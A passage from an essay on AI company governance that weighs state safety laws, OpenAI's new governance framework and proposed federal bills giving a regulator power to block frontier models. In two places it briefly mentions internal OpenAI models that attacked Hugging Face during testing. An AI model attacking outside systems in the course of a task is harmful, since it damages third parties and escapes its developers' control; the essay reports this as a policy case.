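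These laws weaken the premise that outsiders cannot foresee what directors will do. Investors can read the framework, learn of an incident within days and, in time, rely on an auditor to check whether the company follows its own rules. Employees can report a problem instead of resigning or signing a letter. But directors remain free to act on private estimates of the danger, and the laws do not regulate who runs the company.

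Because SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, a company can also respond by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework, which remains in force as a voluntary policy. The new framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. It says OpenAI "may" consult outsiders, while the older one commits the company to work with them on testing. It also applies mainly to models released to the public, although the models that attacked Hugging Face were still internal. The campaign is critical of OpenAI, but anyone can check its comparison against the two texts.

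New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in its best reported quarter. The fine adds almost nothing to R, defined earlier as what a company loses by breaking a promise. Most of the deterrent would have to come from damage to the company's reputation.

### Letting the government block a model

Members of Congress have proposed taking the most important decisions away from companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones:

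- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator these powers but set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.

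A regulator would do more than any change to a board to make the premise about retaliation false. OpenAI's staff could threaten to continue their work at Microsoft because Microsoft had different rules. If one regulator could block models at both companies, staff would gain little by moving. Directors would also no longer have the final say on the riskiest releases, so it would matter less that investors could not replace them.

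The regulator's officials would also have to decide how much weight to give a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and events would almost never show whether they were right. They could surprise investors just as a fearful director could. The Pentagon, for example, imposed sanctions on Anthropic that a court ruled unlawful. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of such surprises. None of the three proposals, as Transformer describes them, would stop a board from dismissing its chief executive without warning.

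### If rivals carry on

A rule that binds every company also addresses the objection that one careful board achieves little if rivals rush ahead. Fried and Reiter raise this objection and add that regulators should not count on most AI companies to appoint mission guardians voluntarily. In the earlier example of five companies, one careful company cuts the chance of a dangerous release from 41 percent to only 35 percent. If a regulator got the error rate of all five down to 1 percent, the chance would be 5 percent. If the fifth company were abroad and out of the regulator's reach, the chance would be about 14 percent.

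Christiano also thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. He joined OpenAI's board anyway, because he believes developers can do a lot alone by improving their safeguards and sharing evidence about the danger.

The objection is weakest for accidents inside a company. If OpenAI's directors refuse to release a profitable model, a rival may release a similar one, but if they had stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, no rival would have had reason to run those tests instead. A careful board can prevent such accidents whatever its competitors do, provided it hears about the problem in time.
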